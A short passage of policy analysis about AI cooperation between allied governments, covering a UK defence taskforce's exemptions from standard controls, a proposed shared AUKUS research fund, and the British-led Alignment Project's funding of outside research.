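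The new British-American defence partnership may avoid some of these delays on the British side. The taskforce responsible for it reports directly to the head of the armed forces and is exempt from some standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. It could therefore start work with an American partner without waiting for the usual approvals. The partnership is too new to show whether the exemptions make a difference, and faster approval also means fewer chances to catch a bad project.

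The United States Studies Centre recommended that the AUKUS countries create a shared fund and divide the rights to whatever it produces. The nearest equivalent for AI safety is the British-led Alignment Project, to which Canada and several companies have contributed. It pays for outside research, so the institutes still have no common budget for testing models together or exchanging staff.
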